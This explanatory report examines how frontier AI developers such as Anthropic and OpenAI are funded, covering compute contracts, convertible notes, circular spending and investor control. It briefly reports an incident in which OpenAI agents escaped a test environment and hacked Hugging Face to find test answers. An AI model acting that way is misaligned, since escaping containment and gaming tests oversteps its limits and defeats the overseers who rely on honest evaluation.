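# Corporate funding of frontier AI: who controls the systems, and what firms protect and disclose

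## What a frontier AI project consists of and how it is paid for

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. They include Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; and Google, which makes Gemini. Their models cost more to build than founders, universities or charities can pay, so the money comes from cloud companies, chip makers, investment funds, lenders and the stock market. In return, some funders get a share of the profits, some get votes, some get a customer that must buy from them for ten years, and a few get to use the technology themselves. How much power this gives them depends partly on what a frontier project consists of and which parts of it someone could take.

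### The parts of a project

The most valuable item is the set of model weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Whoever has the weights and suitable computers can run the model. The weights are stored as files, and a trillion of them, at two bytes each, take up about two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. During training, developers also save checkpoints, snapshots of the unfinished weights, so they can resume after a crash. A backup is any stored copy of weights, checkpoints or code from which someone could restore or continue the project.

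*Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition regulator, describes the other ingredients. It studied the deals that Microsoft, Amazon and Google had made with OpenAI and Anthropic. Training code and training methods are valuable property, and developers keep many of the methods unpublished. Code is as easy to copy as weights, and a method is easy to copy if someone has written it down. But much of a method is knowledge of what failed, which stays in people's heads.

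Training data is expensive to assemble, though cheap to copy. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on more than 15 trillion tokens, which FTC staff equate to roughly 112 million novels. A token is about three quarters of a word. Developers have to gather, clean and sometimes license the text, then pay people to rank the model's answers so that its behaviour can be refined.

A company's staff can leave, although nobody can copy them. In 2024 Microsoft, Amazon and Google each hired leading employees from a smaller AI company (Inflection, Adept and Character.AI respectively), licensed its technology and paid a fee, but did not buy the company. They evidently thought the people and a licence were worth having without the rest of the business.

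The remaining part is compute, the chips and data-centre capacity on which models train and run. It is the only part that nobody can duplicate by a shortcut, because someone must make, house, connect, cool and power the chips. It is also the main expense. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in April 2024 that models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, and that he expected the figure to reach $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. Anthropic spent a total of $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at most 27% of that went on serving customers, and at least $5.9 billion on training, research and the company's own use of Claude.

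So a thief who takes the weights gets the product of all that spending for almost nothing, but would still need chips to run the model widely and skilled people to build its successor. A compute supplier may never see the weights, but the project stops without it.

### Security and secrecy

Because a model's weights and code are so cheap to copy, a developer has to prevent copying. Security consists of measures that stop unauthorised people from taking or altering weights and code, such as encryption and strict limits on who can log in to the machines that hold them. Secrecy is a decision not to tell outsiders what a system is, what it can do or what it has done.

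A firm can be secure without being secretive, and the reverse. One developer might publish its test results and accidents in detail while letting only a handful of employees reach the weights. Another might publish nothing but keep the weights on a server that an intruder could enter with a contractor's stolen password. Some companies release open weights, which anyone may download, and so give up security for that model. They can still be secretive about it, because openness is a spectrum, as the FTC staff point out, and a company may release the weights while withholding the training data and code.

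Some of Anthropic's secrecy protects its bargaining position rather than its models. When the company applied to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it had to file 33 supporting documents, many of them contracts. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that large parts are blacked out, including chip prices and the revenue targets on which Google's funding depends. US securities rules allow companies to redact information that they treat as confidential and that is not material to investors.

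### What funders give and what they get

Funding agreements allocate two kinds of rights. Cash-flow rights are claims on a company's profits or on the proceeds of its sale. Control rights are the power to make decisions through votes, board seats, vetoes or contracts. The two can be held separately. Suppose a developer pays out $1 billion in profit. An investor whose shares carry 30% of the profits but no votes receives $300 million and cannot remove a director. Someone else, who owns one share with 51% of the votes and no claim on the profits, chooses the board, which decides when a new model goes on sale.

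Anthropic has a similar arrangement. After its listing, Amazon held 14.7% of the shares and Google 13.7%, both without votes, according to Sostav's *Amazon и Google получат почти 30% Anthropic после IPO*, while a single share belonging to the founders carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters.

Ordinary shares carry both kinds of rights, usually with one vote per share. A company sells non-voting shares to raise money without giving funders a vote on how it is run. These shares may also suit the funder, because competition authorities examine an investment more closely when it gives the investor influence over a rival.

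A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. Until the exchange, the lender is a creditor who earns interest, has no vote, and has a claim ahead of shareholders if the company fails. If the company does well, the lender takes the shares instead. Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, of which $72.4 billion arose because its convertible notes and similar instruments rose in value as the company did. Accounting rules treat what a company owes its noteholders as a liability, so the increase was recorded as a loss, as Muppidi and Hirsch (2026) explain in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*. The loss from running the business was $693 million.

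Cloud companies can also contribute computing time, as credits or discounts. The FTC staff found that some discounts for AI partners were well above the advertised ones, though they could not compare them with what other large customers negotiate in private. The developer saves cash, but only by using that supplier's machines. Software written for one kind of chip may not run on another, so relying on those machines makes it harder to switch suppliers.

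In a long-term compute contract, the developer commits to buying computing power. Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon's cloud business by April 2036. If it has spent only $80 billion by then, it still owes the remaining $30 billion, and it can cancel only if Amazon commits a material breach, according to Mint's *Explained*. Amazon can count on this revenue when it decides how many data centres to build. It has no votes at Anthropic, no board seat and no observer at board meetings.

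Lenders get interest but usually no vote. Anthropic has a $15 billion credit line from a group of banks, but much larger loans go to companies set up to buy chips and rent them to Anthropic. In a $63 billion deal of this type in October 2026, the chip designer Broadcom gave the lenders a partial guarantee. According to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*, if Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom covers the gap between 72.5% of the outstanding debt and the equipment's sale price. If $10 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $5 billion, Broadcom would pay $2.25 billion and the lenders would lose $2.75 billion.

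Funders can influence a company through the conditions they attach to their money, as well as through votes. Amazon has agreed to provide a further $15 billion, but only in instalments of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches set amounts of computing capacity. Google can make part of its funding depend on revenue. These conditions reward Anthropic for growing but don't give either funder the power to make decisions at the company.

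An AI lab owned outright by a parent company has no outside funders. Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014, reportedly for over $500 million, and the team now called Google DeepMind builds Gemini. The parent holds all the votes, profits and model weights, and can pay for the work from its own resources. Muppidi and Huang note in *Future in motion* that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta have the cash and credit history to buy chips and build data centres, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI have had to rely on others.

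A company that lists its shares on a stock market raises money it never has to repay. In return, it must publish its accounts, its main contracts and the risks it sees. Its new shareholders can sell whenever they like, and they get whatever votes the company's charter attaches to their shares, which may be few.

### The scale of Anthropic's funding

By 30 June 2026 Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion since its founding in 2021 and still had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. The company says it is short of compute, but its large compute bills are still to come because it orders capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and records the expense only when the capacity becomes available, as Mint's *Anthropic has more cash than Nvidia and Apple combined* explains.

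Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that investors had bought 1.127 billion shares in its initial public offering at $83 each, for a total of $93.5 billion. The company received $91.6 billion of this, and existing shareholders who sold shares received the rest. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of non-voting shares in a private sale. Nairametrics' *Anthropic IPO proceeds hit $93.5 billion as underwriters exercise extra share option* (2026) gives the combined total as $119.5 billion. This replaces the $107.3 billion that the press reported on the first day of trading, before the banks running the sale had taken up an option on extra shares.

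By comparison, Anthropic has contracts and leases worth $895.4 billion, nearly all for chips and data centres, running to 2045. The table shows the five largest named suppliers, from Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). The terms of the Broadcom leases come from CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*.

| Supplier | Commitment | How Anthropic can get out |
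|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (equipment leases) | about $161 billion | only after a default |
| Google | at least $121.3 billion | only after a serious breach by Google |
| SpaceX (its AI unit) | up to $120.5 billion | 90 days' notice, from March 2027 |
| Amazon | $110 billion | only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | only after a serious breach by Microsoft |

The headline figure of $895.4 billion includes about $213.8 billion that is not firm, because Anthropic can terminate the contract or because the deal still needs financing, a site or a regulator's approval. Excluding that amount leaves about $680 billion. The headline figure also omits the $125 billion to $150 billion that Anthropic expects to pay for additional Google-designed chips between 2028 and 2031.

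The timing of these payments matters more than their total. About $69.8 billion falls due in the year after 30 September 2026, and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September, according to The Tech Portal, and the November share sales raised about $118 billion before fees. The combined sum, roughly $250 billion, would cover the first year's payments several times over, but only a little more than half of what is due by the end of 2030. Customers or further funders have to supply the rest. Third-quarter revenue was $17 billion and rising quickly, but the company made an operating loss of $567 million. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* quotes Amodei as saying on a podcast early in 2026 that the company would go bankrupt if revenue grew fivefold in a year when it had bought compute for tenfold growth.

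### Circular spending

Several companies in the table are also investors in Anthropic. FTC staff use the term "circular spending" for deals that require a developer to spend a large part of an investor's money on that investor's cloud services. Suppose a cloud company buys $10 billion of a developer's shares, and the developer spends $8 billion of it on the cloud company's services, which cost $5 billion to provide. The investor's net outlay is $7 billion for a stake priced at $10 billion, and it also reports $8 billion in sales. If the developer fails, the shares are worthless, but the investor can still rent the data centres to someone else.

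At least one cloud company saw it roughly this way. In a document that FTC staff obtained, the company reasoned that it could resell the equipment or use it internally if its partner ran out of money. Another put the chance of a large cloud order first in its list of reasons for the partnership. These internal documents are better evidence of why the deals happened than one company's public statement that separate teams negotiated the investment and the cloud contract, though that statement may be true.

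In the early deals, cloud companies got back much of the money they invested in AI developers as payment for cloud services. Muppidi and Huang report that Amazon and Google agreed in 2023 to invest a combined $6 billion in Anthropic, which then spent much of it on their clouds. By the start of 2025, Google had reportedly invested $2.55 billion, and Anthropic had promised to spend at least $3 billion with Google. Critics worry that such deals make demand for AI look larger than it is, since part of the cloud company's revenue is money it invested itself.

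The objection has lost some of its force as the sums have grown. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion while Anthropic undertook to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's computing capacity, according to tportal's *Novi moćan AI savez*. Amazon has invested about $18 billion and may add $15 billion, which would cover less than a third of the $110 billion that Anthropic owes it. Most of the money going to these suppliers will therefore have to come from somewhere else, and paying customers are the obvious place. (Even they often pay through the same companies: 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 arrived through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds, which keep a fee.)

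Broadcom's arrangement is more strictly circular, because no cash changes hands. Anthropic may pay up to $42 billion of its chip rent in convertible notes. The notes carry 9% annual interest, which is added to the debt each quarter, so $1 billion of rent becomes about $1.09 billion of debt after a year. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13%, and Broadcom may convert the notes into shares at 15% below the market price. Reuters' *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 bn to lease its chips* adds that Anthropic is likely to be Broadcom's largest compute customer in 2027. If Anthropic's sales disappoint, Broadcom could lose that customer, hold notes from a weakened borrower, and owe lenders up to about $43 billion under its guarantee on the chips.

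## The case for commercial funding

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit research lab funded by donors rather than investors. They gave $137 million in cash, plus cloud credits and discounts worth at least $100 million, mostly from Microsoft and Google. In 2019 its leaders estimated that they would need about $10 billion to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Donors had covered about 2% of that. OpenAI (2024) gives this shortfall as the reason it set up a for-profit company, which soon took $1 billion from Microsoft. To raise more, it had to show that its technology could earn money before AGI arrived, so it built its first product in 2020. By December 2024 its board was arguing for a change to the company's structure, partly because, it said, investors wanted conventional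 shares with fewer special conditions.

Even $10 billion now looks small, since Anthropic spent nearly that much on compute in the first half of 2026. But the fact that a developer needs capital doesn't mean that funding it makes anyone safer. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's January 2026 document on how it wants its models to behave, makes the stronger claim that commercial success is "central to our mission". It argues that revenue pays for research on frontier models and gives the company more influence over policy and industry norms.

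### Studying the risks and influencing rivals

Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. The most serious risks appear only in the most capable models, so researchers need those models to study them.
2. A developer has the most influence on its rivals when it is one of the leaders.
3. Only commercial capital is large enough to keep a developer at the frontier.
4. So a developer that wants to make AI safer should raise commercial capital and compete.

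Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) contains the fullest defence of the claim about research. The company argued that some dangers may arise only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models. It added that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence would have to come from large models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) compares safety work on the models of 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, because those models could not deceive people to any significant degree or act coherently on their own.

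Events in 2026 support this. In July OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source models, while looking for the answers to the test. Researchers could hardly have observed that in a much weaker model. (Nor would it have happened if OpenAI had not built a stronger one.)

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how he thinks Anthropic influences other companies. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such conversations, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top".

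There is some evidence that rivals do follow. Anthropic pledged not to release models above certain levels of capability until it had strong enough safeguards, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later released similar policies, according to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon announced that his company would also let in independent evaluators, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Anthropic may not deserve all the credit, because Altman said that OpenAI had already been discussing how to pace AI development for weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. A company can also adopt these commitments without giving up much revenue, so they are weaker evidence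 than a rival copying something expensive would be.

Commercial money can pay for more safety research than donors did. Anthropic has said that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research in a sample week of July 2026 went to safety work, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. The rest went to other work, including making models more capable. If safety also took 6% of the $5.9 billion or more that the company spent on compute for its own purposes in the first half of the year, it came to about $350 million, more than OpenAI's early donors gave in total.

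The weakest premise in the case for commercial funding is that safety researchers need to work for a company that builds frontier models. Embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with employee-like access, will test it. If they find as many serious problems as a developer's own staff, a safety-minded group can study frontier models without raising $100 billion to keep building them. Someone still has to build the models, but many companies are willing to.

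### Guarding what one owns

The argument about security is shorter, and it appeals to self-interest rather than good intentions:

1. Model weights cost billions of dollars to produce, and their owner loses much of their value if someone else gets a copy.
2. Firms pay to prevent losses that they would bear themselves.
3. So a company that owns valuable weights has reason to guard them, whether or not it cares about the public.

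Suppose the theft of a model would cost its developer $20 billion in lost sales, and better controls would cut the yearly chance of theft from 3% to 1%. Those controls are worth up to $400 million a year to the developer. A charity or university that gave its model away would have no sales to lose, so it would lack this reason to pay for the controls.

Anthropic treats theft as a business risk, and the controls that keep out competitors can also keep out terrorists. Its prospectus for potential shareholders warns of states, state-sponsored hackers and its own insiders, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Someone might take a job there under a false identity, or outsiders might pressure an employee to hand over data. These warnings give shareholders their own reason to ask what the company is doing about theft. Amodei has also called for stronger protection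 against model theft and unauthorised distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities.

This argument assumes that theft hurts the owner. A competitor who steals the weights and sells a cheaper copy clearly hurts the developer. A foreign intelligence service, however, might copy them quietly and use the model to attack power grids while the developer's customers keep paying as before. The developer would still risk embarrassment and new regulation, but its loss could be far smaller than the public's. If developers protected themselves well against copying by competitors but left known weaknesses that only a state would exploit, that would count against the argument. A later section examines measured levels of security, which bear directly on this.

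### Selling to businesses

Amodei has often argued that customers reward safety. The reasoning runs:

1. Frontier developers earn much of their money from businesses.
2. Businesses prefer models that are reliable, secure and easy to control.
3. The work that makes a model controllable for a customer also makes it less likely to cause a disaster.
4. So the pursuit of revenue pushes developers towards safety.

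Amodei said in 2025 that most of Anthropic's revenue came from businesses that build its models into their own products (Big Technology, *The Making Of Dario Amodei*, 2025). He has also said that enterprises want models they can easily control and understand, and that such models are necessary to avoid disaster (Semafor, *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO*, 2025). Fortune (2026) describes Claude as popular with companies that want to automate coding and research without putting their operations at risk.

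OpenAI makes a similar claim about its structure. Its operating company is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. OpenAI says this ensures that its mission and its commercial success "advance together". It also says that selling its first product taught it how much safety in the real world differs from safety in the lab. That seems right, since millions of customers will try things that no tester thought of.

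Customers value some kinds of safety more than others. A bank will pay for a model that doesn't delete its records, but it gains almost nothing when the same model refuses to help a stranger make a pathogen. It also loses something whenever that safeguard mistakenly blocks an employee's legitimate work.

When Anthropic released new models in September 2026, it said that they would intervene 85% less often on medical and biological questions, and that some users would see roughly 60% fewer interventions related to cybersecurity. At about the same time, OpenAI warned that its Astra model's safeguards might flag legitimate work and slow or stop it. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes Anthropic's message as the commercially friendly one. Intervening less often does not necessarily mean weaker protection, because a more accurate filter raises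 fewer false alarms while catching the same amount of misuse. Judging whether protection weakened would require knowing how much real misuse each version let through.

Anthropic has sometimes given up sales, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. It limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, and decided not to build image and video generators so that it could use the compute for research and safety. These choices are evidence that its leaders care about safety, but poor evidence that customers do, since a company doesn't need to give up revenue to provide something its customers are paying for.

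So the argument depends on how much the safety that customers buy overlaps with the safety that everyone else needs. If large customers moved to a developer with equally reliable models but weaker safeguards against misuse, the overlap would be too small to rely on.

### Keeping methods secret

The fourth argument presents secrecy, which many people count as a cost of commercial AI, as a benefit:

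1. Methods for making models more capable would also help careless or malicious developers.
2. A company that sells access to its models keeps such methods from competitors.
3. So protecting revenue slows the spread of dangerous methods, even if that was never the purpose.

Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress, though it did publish safety research. Its more recent safety roadmap contains redactions, which Anthropic says protect sensitive intellectual property and keep attackers from learning too much about its defences. University researchers usually have the opposite incentive, since they build their careers by publishing.

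How much secrecy achieves depends on how long others take to find the same methods, which may not be long. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in 2022 and held it back for further safety testing, and about three months later OpenAI launched a similar product, ChatGPT. This is a single case, and it involves a product rather than a training method, but it suggests that secrecy does not delay others for long when several teams are working on the same idea.

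Distillation further weakens secrecy, because a competitor can learn from a model's answers without knowing how the model was trained. The more widely a company sells its model, the more answers competitors can collect. If rivals regularly matched unpublished advances within a few months, secrecy would add very little to public safety.

### Hypocrisy and racing

Critics often accuse these companies of hypocrisy. Anthropic tells investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while asking them for money to develop it further. Wharton professor David Hsu told CBS News that the company wants investors to fund a race while it acknowledges that capability could outpace safety.

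Anthropic writes in its constitution for Claude that a "wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. But it argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier than to leave it to others. These views are consistent, just as a fishing crew can vote for a catch limit and keep fishing until it applies, because other boats would take the fish it left behind.

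Consistency doesn't make the answer correct. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a catastrophe would be 10% if Anthropic did not exist, and that its research and example cut this by two percentage points. If its presence also speeds up other developers enough to add one point, the chance falls to 9%, but if it adds three, the chance rises to 11%. Amodei accepts both effects, writing that a company at the front can pull others upward with more force, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record supports its strategy overall, but he doesn't estimate the size of either effect. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) makes a related complaint, that Amodei asserts rather than argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

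The more serious objection is that every new entrant can reason in the same way. OpenAI's founders wanted AGI to go well. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 to pursue their own vision of AI safety, and the two companies now compete for the lead. Each entrant makes it more likely that powerful AI will arrive whatever anyone else does, and the next entrant can then cite this as a reason to join. In its 2024 statement, OpenAI's board presented the "vibrant" competition in the field as a sign of the company's good influence, but someone worried about a race would read this as an admission that OpenAI had helped to fuel one.

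The events of 2022 give some support to both sides. Amodei held Claude back partly to avoid triggering a race, but one company's restraint did not prevent it. But the company that started the race had also been trying to make AI go well, and by March 2024 Anthropic was selling a model that was, by some measures, the most capable available to the public.

Amodei agrees that the race is dangerous. In September 2026 he wrote that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom, and called on the whole industry to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees about the incentives but points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race, and doubts that the industry should police itself. Governments have not been eager to take over. Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, and Xi Jinping dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto. The White House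 has since backed embedded evaluators, a much smaller step.

The racing objection seems stronger against starting a new frontier company, or raising money to overtake the others, than against keeping an existing one running. If Anthropic closed, its customers could go to OpenAI or Google, and the field might slow down very little. Amodei notes that the "Race to the Top" still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead, so his argument justifies staying near the frontier better than it justifies spending whatever it takes to be first.

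A company could show that it takes the danger seriously by delaying its own progress before its rivals agreed to do the same. Limiting the release of Mythos Preview was a partial step, although a model that few customers can use may still help its developer build the next one. But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz interprets the company's prospectus to mean that it will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to build better AI. A month earlier, Amodei had given this use of AI as his first reason for slowing down.

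## The case that investors end up in control

A developer that raises money to make AI safer will eventually face a choice in which safety costs its funders money, such as whether to delay a profitable release. Critics of commercial funding expect the funders to prevail even if they hold few or no votes. Most of these critics have OpenAI in mind. In December 2024 it announced a plan to turn its nonprofit-controlled for-profit company into a public benefit corporation that would run the business itself.

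### Who makes the case

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it money, has sued Altman and others, accusing them of betraying its nonprofit mission. OpenAI countersued Musk, who owns a competitor, claiming that he was trying to slow its business for his own benefit (Fortune, 2025). If Musk is right, a company with more trustworthy leaders might avoid the problem.

Twelve former OpenAI employees were more concerned with who holds power. In a brief for Musk's case, they argued that the nonprofit would "fundamentally violate its mission" if it gave up control of OpenAI's business, according to Firstpost's *Ex-OpenAI staffers side with Elon Musk over firm's for-profit transition, file lawsuit*. (The court declined to accept the brief, because it made factual claims that did not help with the legal questions.)

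Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, three scholars of nonprofit law, make a more conditional claim in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*. They warn that the for-profit side would put profit ahead of the charitable purpose if OpenAI broke the rules that come with nonprofit status. They want a government authority to stay alert, so they presumably think the law could work if enforced.

The fullest statement of the case is Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter that asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop OpenAI's restructuring plan. The signatories included former employees, campaign groups and the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. They pointed out that the nonprofit's directors had a legal duty to put its charitable purpose first, which the two attorneys general could enforce. Directors of a public benefit corporation only have to balance purpose against profit.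 Only shareholders can sue them for getting the balance wrong, and shareholders are unlikely to sue when directors favor profit.

OpenAI had defended its plan by saying that its unusual structure put off investors and skilled staff, who could get ordinary shares from competitors. The signatories answered that OpenAI's duty to the public was the main reason to prefer it to those competitors. If it gave up that duty to stay ahead, the public would have less reason to want it ahead. This is a good answer, but a nonprofit that controls a company far behind the frontier can't do much about what the leading companies build.

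The signatories accepted that a commercial company could in principle build AGI responsibly. They objected that OpenAI had adopted safeguards against investor pressure and now wanted to drop them because of that pressure. By August 2025 OpenAI was saying that the nonprofit would stay in control, but Encode (2025), one of the campaign groups, announced that more than 100 experts, former staff and organisations were still calling for greater transparency about the plan.

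### Decisions that no contract covers

Hart received the 2016 Nobel prize in economics for work that helps explain why a written mission may not be enough. In 1983 he and Sanford Grossman were trying to work out why one firm would buy another when it could sign a contract with it instead. They concluded that contracts are incomplete because nobody can list everything that might happen, so someone has to decide the matters a contract leaves out. They called the power to decide those matters the residual control right, and argued that owning an asset means having that right over it.

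Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, gives the example of a power plant next to a coal mine. The owners sign a long-term contract for coal, but they can't specify every possible impurity. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the problem, because coal with a lot of ash is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn. The contract allows the mine to supply it. The mine's owner can demand a high price for anything better, because bringing coal from elsewhere would cost the plant too much. Economists call this hold-up. If the plant's owner had bought the mine in advance, she could have ordered its manager to dig cleaner coal.

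A funding agreement for an AI company has the same kind of gap. An investor might accept a clause that requires adequate safety testing before each release, but nobody writing it in 2023 could have listed the right tests for the agents of 2026. Whoever had the final say would decide what counted as adequate. If the theory is right, the critics have good reason to care more about who controls OpenAI than about how it words its mission.

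Hart and John Moore later explained, in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, that an owner can dismiss particular workers and keep the rest, whereas a dissatisfied customer can only stop dealing with the whole firm. This power is less useful when the workers are hard to replace. If nobody else could run the coal mine, its manager could demand a huge pay rise for digging cleaner coal, even after the plant's owner had bought the mine. An investor who took over a frontier developer could have the same trouble with its researchers.

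### Why a founder without money gives up control

In 1992 Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton applied these ideas to funding. In their model, a founder has a project but no money, and cares about more than profit. The investor has money and cares only about profit.

Suppose a project costs 60 and the investor gets all the revenue. Releasing the model now would earn 100. Delaying it for tests would earn 50 and have a mission value of 80, which only the founder cares about.

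Delay produces more total value, 130 (50 + 80) rather than 100. But an investor who expects a delay will refuse to fund the project, because he would recover only 50 of the 60. The founder would pay the investor 50 to make up for the lost revenue, because the delay is worth 80 to her, but she has no cash. She can't compensate him with the mission value either, because he doesn't care about it.

They could share control instead. If the founder decides with probability q, and the investor decides otherwise, the investor expects to receive

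50q + 100(1 − q) = 100 − 50q.

This covers the cost of 60 only if q is at most 0.8. With a grant of 10, the founder could always decide, because the investor would put in only 50 and would get it back even after a delay.

| Who decides | Investor pays | Investor expects | Total value less the cost of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor always | 60 | 100 | 40 |
| Founder with probability 0.8 | 60 | 60 | 64 |
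| Founder always | refuses to pay | nothing | 0 (no project) |
| Founder always, with a grant of 10 | 50 | 50 | 70 |

A fairly small gift can therefore give a founder a lot of freedom, but the size of the gift needed depends on the project's cost. If the project cost 90 rather than 60, the founder could decide with a probability of at most 0.2 without a gift, and would need a gift of 40 to always decide. In the original example, the donor covers a sixth of the cost. Donors gave OpenAI cash equal to a little over 1% of the $10 billion that its leaders thought in 2019 they would need.

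Aghion and Bolton showed that it can be best to let the founder decide when the company does well and the investor when it does badly. Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg, whose study Hart cites as support, found terms of this kind in real venture capital contracts. Some investors gained control of the board if earnings fell below a set level, and gave up most of their control if the company did very well. Such terms are awkward for a founder who cares about safety, because a long delay for testing could push earnings below the level at which the investor takes over.

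The example also shows why a founder shouldn't always be in charge. If the delay had a mission value of only 30, releasing now would be better in total (100 against 80), but a founder with no share of the revenue would still choose to delay. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, have a similar worry about OpenAI and Anthropic, which raise money from profit-seeking investors and then let self-appointed people decide how much profit to sacrifice. According to the abstract on LexBlog, the only precedent they know of is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's when Unilever owned it. They argue that the guardians of its mission harmed the investors and achieved the opposite of the mission.

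One failure at an ice-cream company is weak evidence about AI. Also, only the founder values the delay in that example, whereas much of the benefit of testing a dangerous model goes to the public, who are not party to the contract and can't pay the investor to wait. This strengthens the case for giving the decision to someone other than the investor, though not necessarily to the founder, who may misjudge what the public needs.

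### Influence without votes

Hart and Zingales describe how a listed company can lose its principles through what they call "amoral drift". A bidder may offer a high price for the shares while planning to run the company less responsibly. Each small shareholder knows that their own decision won't affect the outcome, so even those who dislike the plan may sell. Directors who expect this adopt the more profitable policy themselves to deter bidders. The possible remedies take power away from ordinary shareholders, for instance by giving some shares more votes than others. Anthropic's founders have such an arrangement.

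*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that these remedies deal with the wrong people. Employees and suppliers who own shares, whom the chapter calls "superstakeholders", want profit as much as other shareholders do and can also bring the company to a halt.

Prospective investors can also influence a developer that will soon need their money. OpenAI said in a court filing that investors in its recent funding rounds had insisted on being able to withhold some of the money they had promised, or reclaim what they had paid with interest, if it failed to simplify its capital structure. According to Fortune, OpenAI would receive the full $40 billion of a 2025 round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank only if it restructured by the end of that year.

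These conditions show that investors could push for changes without a vote, but not exactly which changes they needed. OpenAI's structure capped investors' profits at up to 100 times their investment. *Not for Private Gain* observed that OpenAI had not explained why it couldn't simplify the cap and leave the nonprofit in control. But according to *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, OpenAI conceded that the nonprofit's oversight had itself deterred investors. This fits the worked example's prediction that investors hold back when they expect someone else to put the mission first.

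A compute supplier has influence because a developer can't work without it. Altman told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut it off from its servers. OpenAI would not need to hear that threat from Microsoft to take it into account. FTC staff found that some cloud companies also had rights to consultation or exclusive treatment, and could see their partners' finances and customer usage. The staff warned that the terms could make it harder for developers to change suppliers.

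In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2025), joined by her colleague Andrew Ferguson, did not accept that warning and dissented from the section on possible effects. But she wrote that the report left no doubt that Google, Amazon and Microsoft play significant roles in shaping AI products and markets.

Staff who hold shares have their own reasons to want growth. In February 2024, OpenAI employees could sell shares at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. Ignoring dilution, a $1 million holding would have grown to about $2.8 million. Staff who receive only a salary may prefer a steady company that will still employ them in five years, but those with shares have a financial reason to back riskier, more profitable plans.

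A funder with compute can also offer to hire the developer's staff. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Microsoft offered jobs to all of the company's employees, many of them threatened to leave, and the board took him back within days. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* treats this as a likely case of pressure from superstakeholders, but describes its account as partly speculative. The staff may also have acted out of loyalty to Altman or distrust of a board that had explained itself badly. Whatever their motives, the offer made their threat much more credible because they could leave together and still have work.

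A developer could weaken this pressure by linking its staff's shares to its safety record. But someone would have to measure safety fairly, and such shares usually pay out after about three years, possibly before the worst problems appear. Legal scholars have also proposed bonds that a company need not repay if it meets its social goals. The company could use the money to pay staff in cash rather than shares. In the worked example, such a bond would serve the same purpose as the grant. But few investors want to lend on those terms, and a frontier developer would need many such investors.

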